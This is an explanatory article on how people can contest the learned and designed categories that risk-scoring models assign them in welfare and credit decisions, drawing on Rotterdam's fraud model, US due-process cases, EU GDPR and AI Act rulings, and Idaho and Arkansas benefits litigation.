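# Contesting the categories that AI models apply to people

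## What a learned category is and what contesting one means

Governments and lenders use statistical models to sort people into categories such as "likely fraud", "high risk" or "poor payer", and treat them differently as a result. Officials designed some of these categories and wrote down their definitions. Others are learned categories, which are groupings that a model forms or applies because of patterns in its training data (the past cases it learned from), whether or not anyone named them. Contesting a decision based on such a category means arguing that the decision was wrong or impermissible and that someone should review or reverse it. The European Union recognises a right to do this, and *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argued for one in the United States. What a person needs to use such a right depends a good deal on where the category came from.

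### A claimant in Rotterdam

Pepita Ceelie, who was 61 and chronically ill, lived on welfare benefits in the Dutch city of Rotterdam. In 2021 the city's risk-scoring model selected her for a fraud investigation. As Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) recounts, she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing. The city had first investigated her in 2015 and found none then either.

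Outsiders know unusually much about the model because journalists from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained it, along with its code and training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the inputs were 315 recorded facts and judgements about each recipient, from age and district to caseworkers' remarks on physical appearance. The model learned to predict a training label, "yes fraud" or "no fraud", which the city had given to each of 12,707 people it had already investigated.

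The training procedure used these cases to build 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions ("Is your gender female?") in which each answer determines the next question, until the person reaches an end point, or leaf, that carries a number. Each tree had up to nine questions, and each new tree corrected mistakes left by the earlier ones. Each person gets one number from each tree, and these 500 numbers are the model's internal representation of that person, meaning what it computes about the case between input and output. In a neural network, the counterpart is a long list of numbers with no questions attached, and reading it takes special methods. The model adds up the 500 numbers and rescales the total to give a score between 0 and 1. Officials set the threshold by rank. They sorted the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and treated the top tenth as high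 risk. The decision was to investigate, and an average of about 1,000 recipients a year were investigated.

As the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, stresses, the model only helped to choose whom to invite for an interview, and a consultant then determined whether the benefit was lawful. This is little help to Ceelie, because the investigators cleared her and the consultant's decision left her nothing to appeal. She might want to contest her selection instead.

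The journalists let her enter her own details into a working copy of the model. The copy gave a score of 0.3483 when every input was set to an average value. Having no plan to find work raised the score to 0.4174, and twenty years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside central Rotterdam raised it above 0.4 again, and changing the gender from male to female raised it to 0.5123. Adding her divorce and her adult son, who does not live with her, brought the score to 0.643, which counted as high risk.

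The effect of each of these steps depends on a person's other answers, because men and women go down different branches of a tree, where the questions differ. When Braun and colleagues switched the gender of everyone in the training data, the average score moved by almost 0.02. Ceelie's score moved by about 0.1.

### Four kinds of category

Ceelie was in several categories at once, and they had different origins. "Divorced", "female" and "lives outside the centre" are recorded attributes. The welfare administration chose to record them, they have names, and the person usually knows which ones apply to her, though a recorded attribute can lose its meaning. One of Rotterdam's fields stored each person's language as a numerical code, and according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), half the people in the data had the code 0. The city did not know what 0 stood for.

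"Likely fraud" is a predicted outcome, chosen by whoever defines the training label. It has a name, but the name can be more specific than what the label records. Rotterdam's label covered both honest mistakes on a form and deliberate cheating. The city's own register entry avoids the word "fraud" and uses "unlawfulness", which is closer to what investigators had recorded.

The choice of name matters in current practice too. In October 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review, with staff making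 all decisions. Both statements can be true, since the department describes these reviews as checks on claims "at risk of being incorrect". A claimant who wants to dispute her selection would first have to find out whether the model was predicting fraud or error.

"High risk" is a designed band. Officials in Rotterdam set its cut-off at the top tenth of scores and named it; nothing in the data determined the cut-off. Because the cut-off is based on rank, the band always contains a tenth of the people scored, however honest they are, and a person can enter it when other people's scores fall, even if nothing in her own life has changed.

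Nobody chose the groupings inside the trees, and they have no names. A tree with nine yes-or-no questions divides the whole welfare population into at most ten groups, and Ceelie belonged to one such group in each of 500 trees. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) calls groups of this sort "incomprehensible". The characteristic that defines the group may mean nothing to a human observer, as with single pixels or mouse movements. In other cases people understand the characteristic but not where the boundary falls, as when a classifier clusters people by how often they use certain words. The groups in Rotterdam's trees are closer to this second kind. Anyone can understand each question, but the people sorted into the same group need not form one that society has ever had a word for. Wachter adds that people very often do not know that they belong to such a group.

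Both "likely fraud", as the model applies it, and the groupings at the leaves are learned categories. There is a point in disputing a leaf even though no official ever acted on one. Officials saw scores and a ranked list, but each score is just the leaf numbers combined, so an unfounded association at the leaves affects a person's score. She does not always have to see the grouping to object to its effect. Ceelie found out that her gender counted against her by changing one entry and watching the result.

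Finding out which category caused the harm is a harder problem. Oran, another Rotterdam resident, received a letter in February 2018 saying he was under investigation. He cleared his name in court in June 2021, and he had to request his files to learn how the city had picked him. His risk score was in the top 15 percent, and his zip code, a history of depression and social workers' assessments had raised it. But the city had picked him because it was checking single men, not because the model had selected him. If he had built his case on the score, he would have contested a category that played no part in the decision.

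### Contest, recourse and justification

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes for which a person who receives an unwelcome decision may want an explanation. Contesting concerns a decision already made, and they define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They also count demands for review, correction or a fresh run of the procedure as demands of this kind.

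Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. In Ceelie's case, it might have meant agreeing on a plan to find work. Advice on how to do this presupposes cooperation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, whereas someone who contests it believes it is wrong. Huang and Grote call contesting adversarial for that reason, and they note that the institution may have an interest in keeping the error hidden.

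The two purposes also call for different facts. Recourse depends on features that the person can change, while a discrimination challenge usually depends on fixed ones, such as gender, race or age. A letter advising Ceelie to make a plan to find work could have been accurate but useless for arguing that the city had treated her unfairly.

Justifying a model means showing that it is defensible to use it on this population at all. Experts have to establish this, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the authority, whereas in a contest the affected person has to detect the error. Rotterdam's justification was weak. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than random selection. The model's training data contained 52 people under the age of 27, where a representative set would have had about 880. These are good reasons to withdraw a model,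 and Rotterdam did suspend it in 2021, but they do not show that Ceelie's score was wrong. A better record would not have shown that her score was right either, because a model that is accurate for 95 percent of people could still be wrong about her.

Huang and Grote distinguish contest from justification more sharply than some others do, though they acknowledge a broader definition by Alfrink and colleagues that includes protection against illegitimate systems in general. They do so for a practical reason: what a public authority must publish about a model differs from what one person needs to know about one decision. They also assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. If a human makes the final decision, the affected person also needs to know how that human interpreted the score.

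Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which is met when the information is enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, which is met when it is enough to reverse the decision. They base their definition on the triggering standard, so a serious possibility of error is enough. Ceelie's experiment with the gender entry would plausibly meet that standard, since it suggests that a characteristic with no obvious bearing on honesty raised her score. To overturn the selection on that ground, she would have to show that a man whose other details were the same as hers would have ranked below the cut-off. Her experiment does not settle this, because she changed the gender before she had entered her son and her divorce.

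A score alone meets neither standard. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She has an explanation of a sort, but she cannot verify the number, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence.

### What a person may dispute

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a formal account that helps locate the possible errors. In simplified notation, let y be 1 if the person has the property in question (here, having broken the rules) and 0 if not. Let x stand for her true features and x′ for the features on file. Let p(x) be the true probability that y = 1 for someone with features x, let q be the model's estimate of that probability, and let t be the threshold. Ideally the institution would flag her only if y = 1. Since it cannot observe y, the best it can do with these features is to flag her if p(x) > t. In practice, it flags her if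 q(x′) > t.

The file may be wrong, the estimate may be wrong, or both may be right and she is an exception, a person with risky-looking features who did nothing. The scheme assumes that y is worth predicting and that the institution is entitled to act on the prediction. Its proposers deliberately set aside challenges to these assumptions, but an affected person has no reason to. She can dispute the recorded facts, her placement in the category, what the category means, and whether it should be used at all.

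To dispute the facts, Ceelie needs her own record and hardly anything about the model. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank turns down because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. An explanation of what would have changed the outcome might happen to expose the error, but asking her to check the record would do so reliably. Checking the record would not always be enough in Rotterdam's system, which recorded any comment in the field for caseworkers' general observations as a 1 and a blank as a 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The 1 would be correct in both cases, so someone checking it would also need the caseworker's comment and the rule that turned it into a number to see what had gone wrong.

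Disputing the placement means accepting the facts but denying the conclusion. To do this, Ceelie needs her score, the cut-off, some way of seeing how the score responds to changes, and facts that the model never had. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model places Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is sound for most vegans, who tend to take in less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. Inspecting the model would not reveal his condition, so he has to know that it matters and raise it himself.

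Even with full access, there may be no single answer to why a person is in a category. The journalists started with an imaginary, typical man of 30, in place 16,815 on Rotterdam's list, and changed him step by step into a struggling single mother. Becoming a woman added 4,542 places, having two children added 2,134, and the end of a long relationship added 3,267. This brought the total to 26,758, still below the top tenth, which began at 27,000. Trouble paying bills then added 1,959 places, enough to move her into the top tenth. But the journalists chose the order of the changes, and in a different order, another change could have been the one that put her there.

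Ceelie's own file is nearly useless in a dispute about what the category means. She needs to know how the city labelled its past cases and how those cases came to its attention. About half the people in the training data were labelled for illegality, but investigators found some form of illegality in only around 21 percent of a random sample. This is one reason not to read her score of 0.643 as a 64 percent chance that she had done something wrong. The other is that the label would have treated a late report of a small change in her household the same as a planned deception.

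In the last dispute, she accepts for the sake of argument that the record is accurate, the prediction sound and the label clear, but questions whether the city may select people for investigation by gender or by how well they speak Dutch. To argue this, she needs the full list of inputs, the purpose, the legal basis and a comparison of how often the model flags different groups. She also needs to know who is accountable for the system, which *Contesting Automated Decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) includes among the elements of its model for contesting such decisions. The consulting firm Accenture developed Rotterdam's model, and the city took over in 2018.

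Official descriptions of a model are not always reliable. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model did not process age. Braun and colleagues, who had the model file for 2020 and 2021 and the city's internal evaluations, found that age was by far its most important variable. Their finding is better evidence for the year in which the city selected Ceelie. A claimant who relied on the register would have dropped the argument about age, which may have been the best one available to her or to a younger neighbour.

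Challenges usually fail when information is missing, but in a dispute about use, the missing information can also be the reason a challenge succeeds. In February 2020 a Dutch court found SyRI, a national system for identifying likely fraudsters, unlawful. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the government had not disclosed the risk models, the indicators or the data, and the court held that the system breached the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough.

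## Working out what process the person is owed

The SyRI judgment rested on the right to private life, but people who dispute a category more often rely on a right to learn the reasons for a decision and respond to them. Lawyers use the word "process" for the steps an institution must take when it decides against someone. How much process the institution owes depends on who made the decision, what the person stands to lose and, in Europe, how much a human took part.

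### Notice and a hearing before benefits stop

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and leaves the courts to work out what that requires. For welfare, the founding case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In New York City, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified first discussed it with her. A supervisor then sent her a letter giving the reasons, and she had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. She could appear in person before an independent hearing officer only after that. One of the recipients who sued, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use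 drugs.

The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. Someone who loses welfare by mistake has nothing to live on while she waits, and struggling to find food and rent makes it harder for her to fight the decision. The city had to give her timely notice detailing its reasons and let her speak in person, question the witnesses against her, and bring a lawyer, though it did not have to pay for one. The person deciding the case could not have taken part in the original decision, had to rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

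The judges found no fault with the content of New York's notices, because the recipient learned the precise questions about her eligibility from the letter and the talk with her caseworker together. A letter with nothing but a model's "high risk" rating would fail by this measure, since she would have no question to answer. The judges also repeated an older rule that when a decision depends on facts, the government must disclose the evidence it uses to prove its case, so that the person can show it is untrue. If an agency stops payments because a model placed someone in "likely fraud", that category is part of the evidence it must disclose.

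If the model only prompts an investigation and the investigator then finds undeclared income, the agency can plausibly argue that it need not disclose the category, because the evidence against the person is now the income. Pepita Ceelie would have an even weaker claim under American law, because an investigation that leaves her benefits intact does not deprive her of property.

Recipients have a property interest in their benefits because a statute entitles them to payment as long as they qualify. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have one too, so a model that screens applications may face less constitutional scrutiny than one that flags existing recipients.

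Due process binds only the government. A bank can refuse a loan based on a learned category without holding a hearing, and the applicant must rely on the credit statutes instead. An agency that buys its model from a company still owes process to the people it decides about, but it may not have the information they need. For this reason, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which grew out of a workshop of officials, technologists and claimants' lawyers, recommends that government contracts require suppliers to make decisions contestable and bar them from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. It also recommends that agencies never let the model's criteria replace the legal ones. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", the claimant must be free to prove necessity with facts that the model does not consider.

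### Weighing the value of another safeguard

Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, objected that the majority had weighed the recipient's interest against the government's, and that "there is nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be". Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court struck the balance in the government's favor.

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and informed him by letter that his disability had ceased. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His payments stopped without a hearing. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the court opinion in his case. Under that opinion, a court deciding what process is due considers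 three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure and the probable value of any additional safeguard; and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court expected that wrongly stopping them would do less harm than wrongly stopping the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, although it accepted that getting a hearing and a final decision took more than a year. The risk of error seemed lower because most cases depended on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports" by doctors who had examined the person. The agency also let recipients see everything in their files and answer in writing before payments stopped. Finally, hearings on demand would cost money that might come out of other recipients' benefits.

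An agency that uses a learned category cannot simply rely on the reasoning in *Mathews*. No one examined the person before the model placed her in a group, and her file may contain only a score. In *Mathews*, full access to the file was one of the safeguards that made an earlier hearing unnecessary, so the less she can see, the weaker the agency's comparison to that case.

The test is easier to apply as a comparison. Let e₀ be the rate of wrongful decisions under the present procedure, e₁ the rate with the new safeguard, H the average harm of a wrongful decision, and C the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth requiring if

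(e₀ − e₁) × H > C.

Suppose a benefits agency is considering whether to name, in each notice that it is stopping someone's payments, the category that counted against her. At present 8 percent of these decisions are wrong. If the notices named the category, people would catch enough mistakes to bring the rate down to 5 percent. A wrongful stop does $1,200 of harm on average, and identifying and explaining the category costs $20 per case. Then

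(0.08 − 0.05) × $1,200 = $36,

which is more than $20, so the agency should disclose the category. Over 10,000 cases it would spend $200,000 to prevent 300 wrongful stops and $360,000 of harm.

The result depends heavily on the error rates. Disclosure is worth its cost only if it lowers the rate by at least 1.67 percentage points ($20 divided by $1,200). If errors fell from 8 percent to 6.5, the benefit would be $18 and the agency would not have to disclose the category. Nor would it have to if disclosure helped cheats avoid detection and this cost the agency more than another $16 per case.

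Agencies rarely know these rates. In *Mathews* the parties could not agree on how often officials reversed their decisions, and offered figures from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions. Neither figure is an error rate, because the lower one excludes mistakes that nobody appealed, and some of the reversals in the higher one may reflect new evidence, since between 30 and 40 percent of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. If 3.3 percent of decisions are wrong, disclosure has to prevent half of the errors to be worth $20, but if 20 percent are wrong, preventing one in twelve is enough. An agency that has never disclosed its categories also does not know how many errors disclosure would catch. It could find out by naming the category in a random half of its notices and having independent reviewers check a sample of cases from each half.

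An average can also hide large differences in harm between people. A mean harm of $1,200 could come from 90 people in every hundred losing $300 each and the other ten losing $9,300 each. If disclosure lowers the error rate by three percentage points in both groups, it is worth $9 per case for the first group and $279 for the second. The *Mathews* majority accepted this kind of averaging, and wrote that the "generality of cases" should shape procedure, not "the rare exceptions". Eldridge himself may have been an exception. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

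The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected within months of the judgment that the Court had valued procedure only as a means to accurate results. In the example, the agency is right about 92 people in every hundred, and the calculation gives no weight to whether those 92 learn why they lost their income. *Goldberg* had rested partly on a national commitment "to foster the dignity and well-being of all persons". One could add a sum for dignity to the left side of the comparison, but there is no agreed way to set it, and a small enough sum would not change the result.

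The opinion contains no formula, and the majority denied that financial cost alone could control the result. It also described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". If that is a minimum, an agency that stops payments because of a category would have to disclose the category regardless of how the $36 and the $20 compare, since the category is the case against the person. The two figures would matter for deciding on further safeguards, such as a copy of the model on which she could test her own details.

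### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds any controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data, so a bank and a welfare office face much the same rules. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with her explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records, and they would have applied to the history of depression that raised Oran's score in Rotterdam if the city had selected him by model alone.

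The process a person is owed depends on what counts as a decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court (CJEU, 2023) ruled on a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the agency to disclose her data and remove entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also said that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

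According to the judgment, scoring assumes that one can predict a person's behaviour by placing her in a group of people with comparable characteristics who behaved in a certain way. The bank refused OQ because of her place in such a group, since an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on that score to grant, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise OQ would have had no one to ask for the information, because the agency that held it would not have made a decision, and the bank that made the decision would generally not have had it.

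Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) observed that this was the first time the judges had interpreted Article 22. They read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a score that meets the test is unlawful unless an exception covers it. Article 22 spells out the right to contest only for decisions based on contract or consent, whereas a welfare office would usually rely on a law. The judges closed this gap too. In their view, such a law must also let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and challenge the decision.

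It is less clear whether a person in Ceelie's position could use the ruling. The judges reasoned from a situation with three parties, while Rotterdam both scored its recipients and investigated them. The judges read "decision" broadly, and an investigation of more than five months could well count as a significant effect. But she would also have to show that the score largely determined her selection. Each year the city investigated only about a third as many people as there were in the highest-scoring tenth, so a high score led to an investigation much less reliably than a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal.

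### What an explanation has to contain

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The facts of the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) show how little a company might offer. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

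An Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. He listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor received in her case, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The intervals would have shown CK where the model's boundaries lay, for example if it treated everyone between two ages alike. The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information against a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU whether the company must list its profile categories and explain how each affects the rating.

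The CJEU held that the person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation is meant to let her express her view and contest the decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy the duty, because she could not follow either. But the complexity of the model does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

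The judges suggested that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This kind of counterfactual explanation can reveal the effect of a learned category that has no name, much as Ceelie discovered the effect of her gender by changing one entry. But it does not show what the category means, how the operator labelled its past cases or whether the pattern is sound. A company could therefore comply by telling CK that a different address would have got her the contract, and she would still not know which category the model had put her in.

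The word "actually" gives her some protection against an invented answer. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the profiling that led to the refusal, including any difference between that profiling and the flattering score. She can also use the general right of access to personal data, which covers data the controller has generated, to obtain the profile itself and check that the inputs are correct. This right does not depend on Article 22, so it would help someone like Ceelie even if no automated decision took place.

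### Trade secrets

Companies often respond to these requests by claiming that the information is a trade secret. Under EU law, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even if it qualifies, the company must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute generally excluded access when granting it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state may not decide the outcome of the balancing in advance.

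This improves on OQ's position because somebody outside the company sees the evidence. But a judge who examines a category in private doesn't know the affected person's life as she does. In Huang and Grote's example, only Yaojun could have raised the thalassemia that made him an exception. An authority that balances these interests should disclose at least the facts the person would need in order to object, which need not include the source code or the exact weights.

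### Rights that were new or changing in December 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision relies on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects on her and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The annex covers systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, as well as several used in migration. Because the right includes decisions in which a human takes part, it could apply to cases that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

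Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general, but it is doubtful whether anyone can enforce it yet. A few days before that date, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union explains that the new dates apply to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* interprets the amendment as not changing the dates of obligations it does not specifically address.

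However, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which under the amended Article 113 applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the list in Annex III already exists, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 in the same amendment. Both readings are tenable, so it would be unwise to base a challenge on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

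The amendment keeps a grace period for models that are already in service when the high-risk rules start, as long as their design does not change significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the compliance date for systems intended for public authorities, so a welfare office with an old model could have several more years to comply.

The European Commission has also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its wider Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state when a controller may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving the person a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*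 (2026) explains that legislators separated the AI Act changes from this package to pass them quickly, and that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026. Until those changes become law, the text that the CJEU interpreted in SCHUFA still applies.

Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most lawful grounds, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If staff in the Department for Work and Pensions' Universal Credit test are meaningfully involved,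 a claimant the model flags cannot use them and must rely on her general right of access and ordinary administrative law.

Some US states have begun to give people rights against private companies that the Constitution does not. Under Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to decide against someone on a matter such as lending or essential government services must tell that person its main reasons, how far the system contributed, and what kinds of data it used. The organisation must also let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed the start from February to June 2026 and has been under pressure to revise the Act. Anyone relying on it will need to check which version applied when the decision was made.

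California lets consumers ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. Its privacy agency has added rules on automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Consumers will be able to ask about the technology's logic and the result in their own case. They will also be able to opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human with the authority to change the decision. The rules do not cover state agencies. They also do not cover much of the data that banks hold, because the California statute exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law.

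### What the operator must be able to produce

| Legal duty | When it applies | What the operator must be able to produce about its categories |
|---|---|---|
| US due process | A government body takes away benefits or another protected interest | Reasons that the person can answer, and the category and the evidence for it if the decision rests on them |
| GDPR Article 15(1), general right of access | Any controller processes her personal data | The facts on file about her, and the score or profile generated from them |
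| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision significantly affects her, including a score on which another organisation draws strongly | An intelligible account of how the model actually used her data to place her, such as which changes would have altered the result |
| GDPR Article 22 | The same decisions, where an exception permits them | The legal ground for using the category, and a human who can hear her objection to it and change the outcome |
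| GDPR rule on trade secrets | The operator wants to withhold part of the explanation | The withheld information, for the data protection authority or court to examine |
| AI Act Article 86 | A decision relies on a high-risk system in Annex III; enforceability is doubtful before 2 December 2027 | The part that the system's category played in the decision, and the decision's main elements |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a human who can reconsider her placement |
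| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | A high-risk system contributes to an adverse decision on a matter such as credit or essential services | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the kinds and sources of data behind the placement |
| California automated decision rules | A business within the rules makes a significant decision; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | The logic of the system, its output about her, and how the business used that output |

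## What courts found missing in automated benefits decisions

The best-known rulings on automated benefits decisions mostly concern formulas, scoring sheets and data matching, and few of the systems learned from data. The rulings are still a useful guide to what judges will expect of an agency that uses a learned category, because the people who sued complained that a computer had put them in a group and that they could not find out why or show that the grouping was wrong.

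### Idaho's disability budgets

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for about 3,600 Idaho adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The state sets a yearly budget for each of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), an assessor visits the person and fills in a six-page form, which includes, for example, a choice of four levels of help with using the toilet. Software then adjusts a starting figure by a dollar amount for each answer. For one participant, K.C., the starting figure for 2011 to 2012 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and raised or lowered the total for other answers.

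In July 2011 the state changed the tool's starting figure, variables and weights, and many budgets fell, some by as much as 42 percent. The notices gave only the new amount, according to midpage (2015), a case-law service. A participant therefore could not tell whether the assessor had marked a different answer or the state had assigned less money to the same answer. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* alleges that the state called its methods "secrets".

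The plaintiffs won an order restoring the old budgets until the state wrote a proper notice, which took years. Judge Lynn Winmill rejected one draft because it listed factors that might have mattered to anyone. *On Medicaid cuts* (The Spokesman-Review, 2014) quotes him as saying that it did "not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". A later draft let the assessor tick a box to say she had "observed or verified" an improvement. Winmill rejected this too, because if she had relied on somebody else's remark, the participant would not know what it was and could not answer it.

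He then examined how the state had built the tool. Its staff began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. They dropped hundreds more because the Medicaid numbers matched nobody or the figures were unbelievable, such as a budget of $24 million. They loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, about a fifth of the original set. One region of the state was substantially underrepresented.

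The state's analyst answered that the remaining sample was statistically significant. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found. The state also argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but by its own estimates the tool set too low a budget for 10 to 15 percent of people, and the average does not help them. Nobody had checked how many budgets were too small. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 percent of those they looked at. That is a poor result for the disputed budgets, though it can't be taken as the error rate for the whole programme, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

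Winmill held that the tool's unreliability itself "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", so even a perfectly clear notice would not have been enough. Assessors also used a 20-page booklet to score people's abilities and behaviour, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the answers but not copy them or use them at a hearing, because the publisher claimed copyright and feared that people would prepare for the test. Weighing these interests under *Mathews*, Winmill found that issuing a confidentiality order and releasing only the scoring pages would do much to protect the publisher.

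The state had 90 days to produce plans for making the booklet available, testing and improving the tool, defining the vague "health and safety" standard it applied on appeal, and finding each participant someone competent to help. In a partial settlement, it also agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods. The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers brought the case, reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that Idaho had still not introduced a fair replacement when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

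### Care hours set by rules that nobody had adopted

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid needed, commonly up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which sorted people into tiers by their assessment answers and gave each tier a fixed number of hours. The court in *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (Justia, 2022) recounts that almost half of the recipients lost services. Those who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43 percent (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, Justia). Among the consequences, midpage (2017) lists people going without food and remaining in soiled clothing.

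The software also contained mistakes. In 2018 Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the company implementing the system had used a version that didn't account for diabetes problems, and that it had not coded cerebral palsy properly. Hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A recipient with cerebral palsy could have read her file and found every entry correct, because the mistake was in how the software used the entries to assign a tier. Someone had to compare the running code with the published design to find it.

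In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge ordered the department to send notices that explain each cut in plain terms, refer to the method, and are "as specific as reasonably practicable about the beneficiary's health conditions". In a tier system, such a notice comes close to naming the answers that moved the person down a tier.

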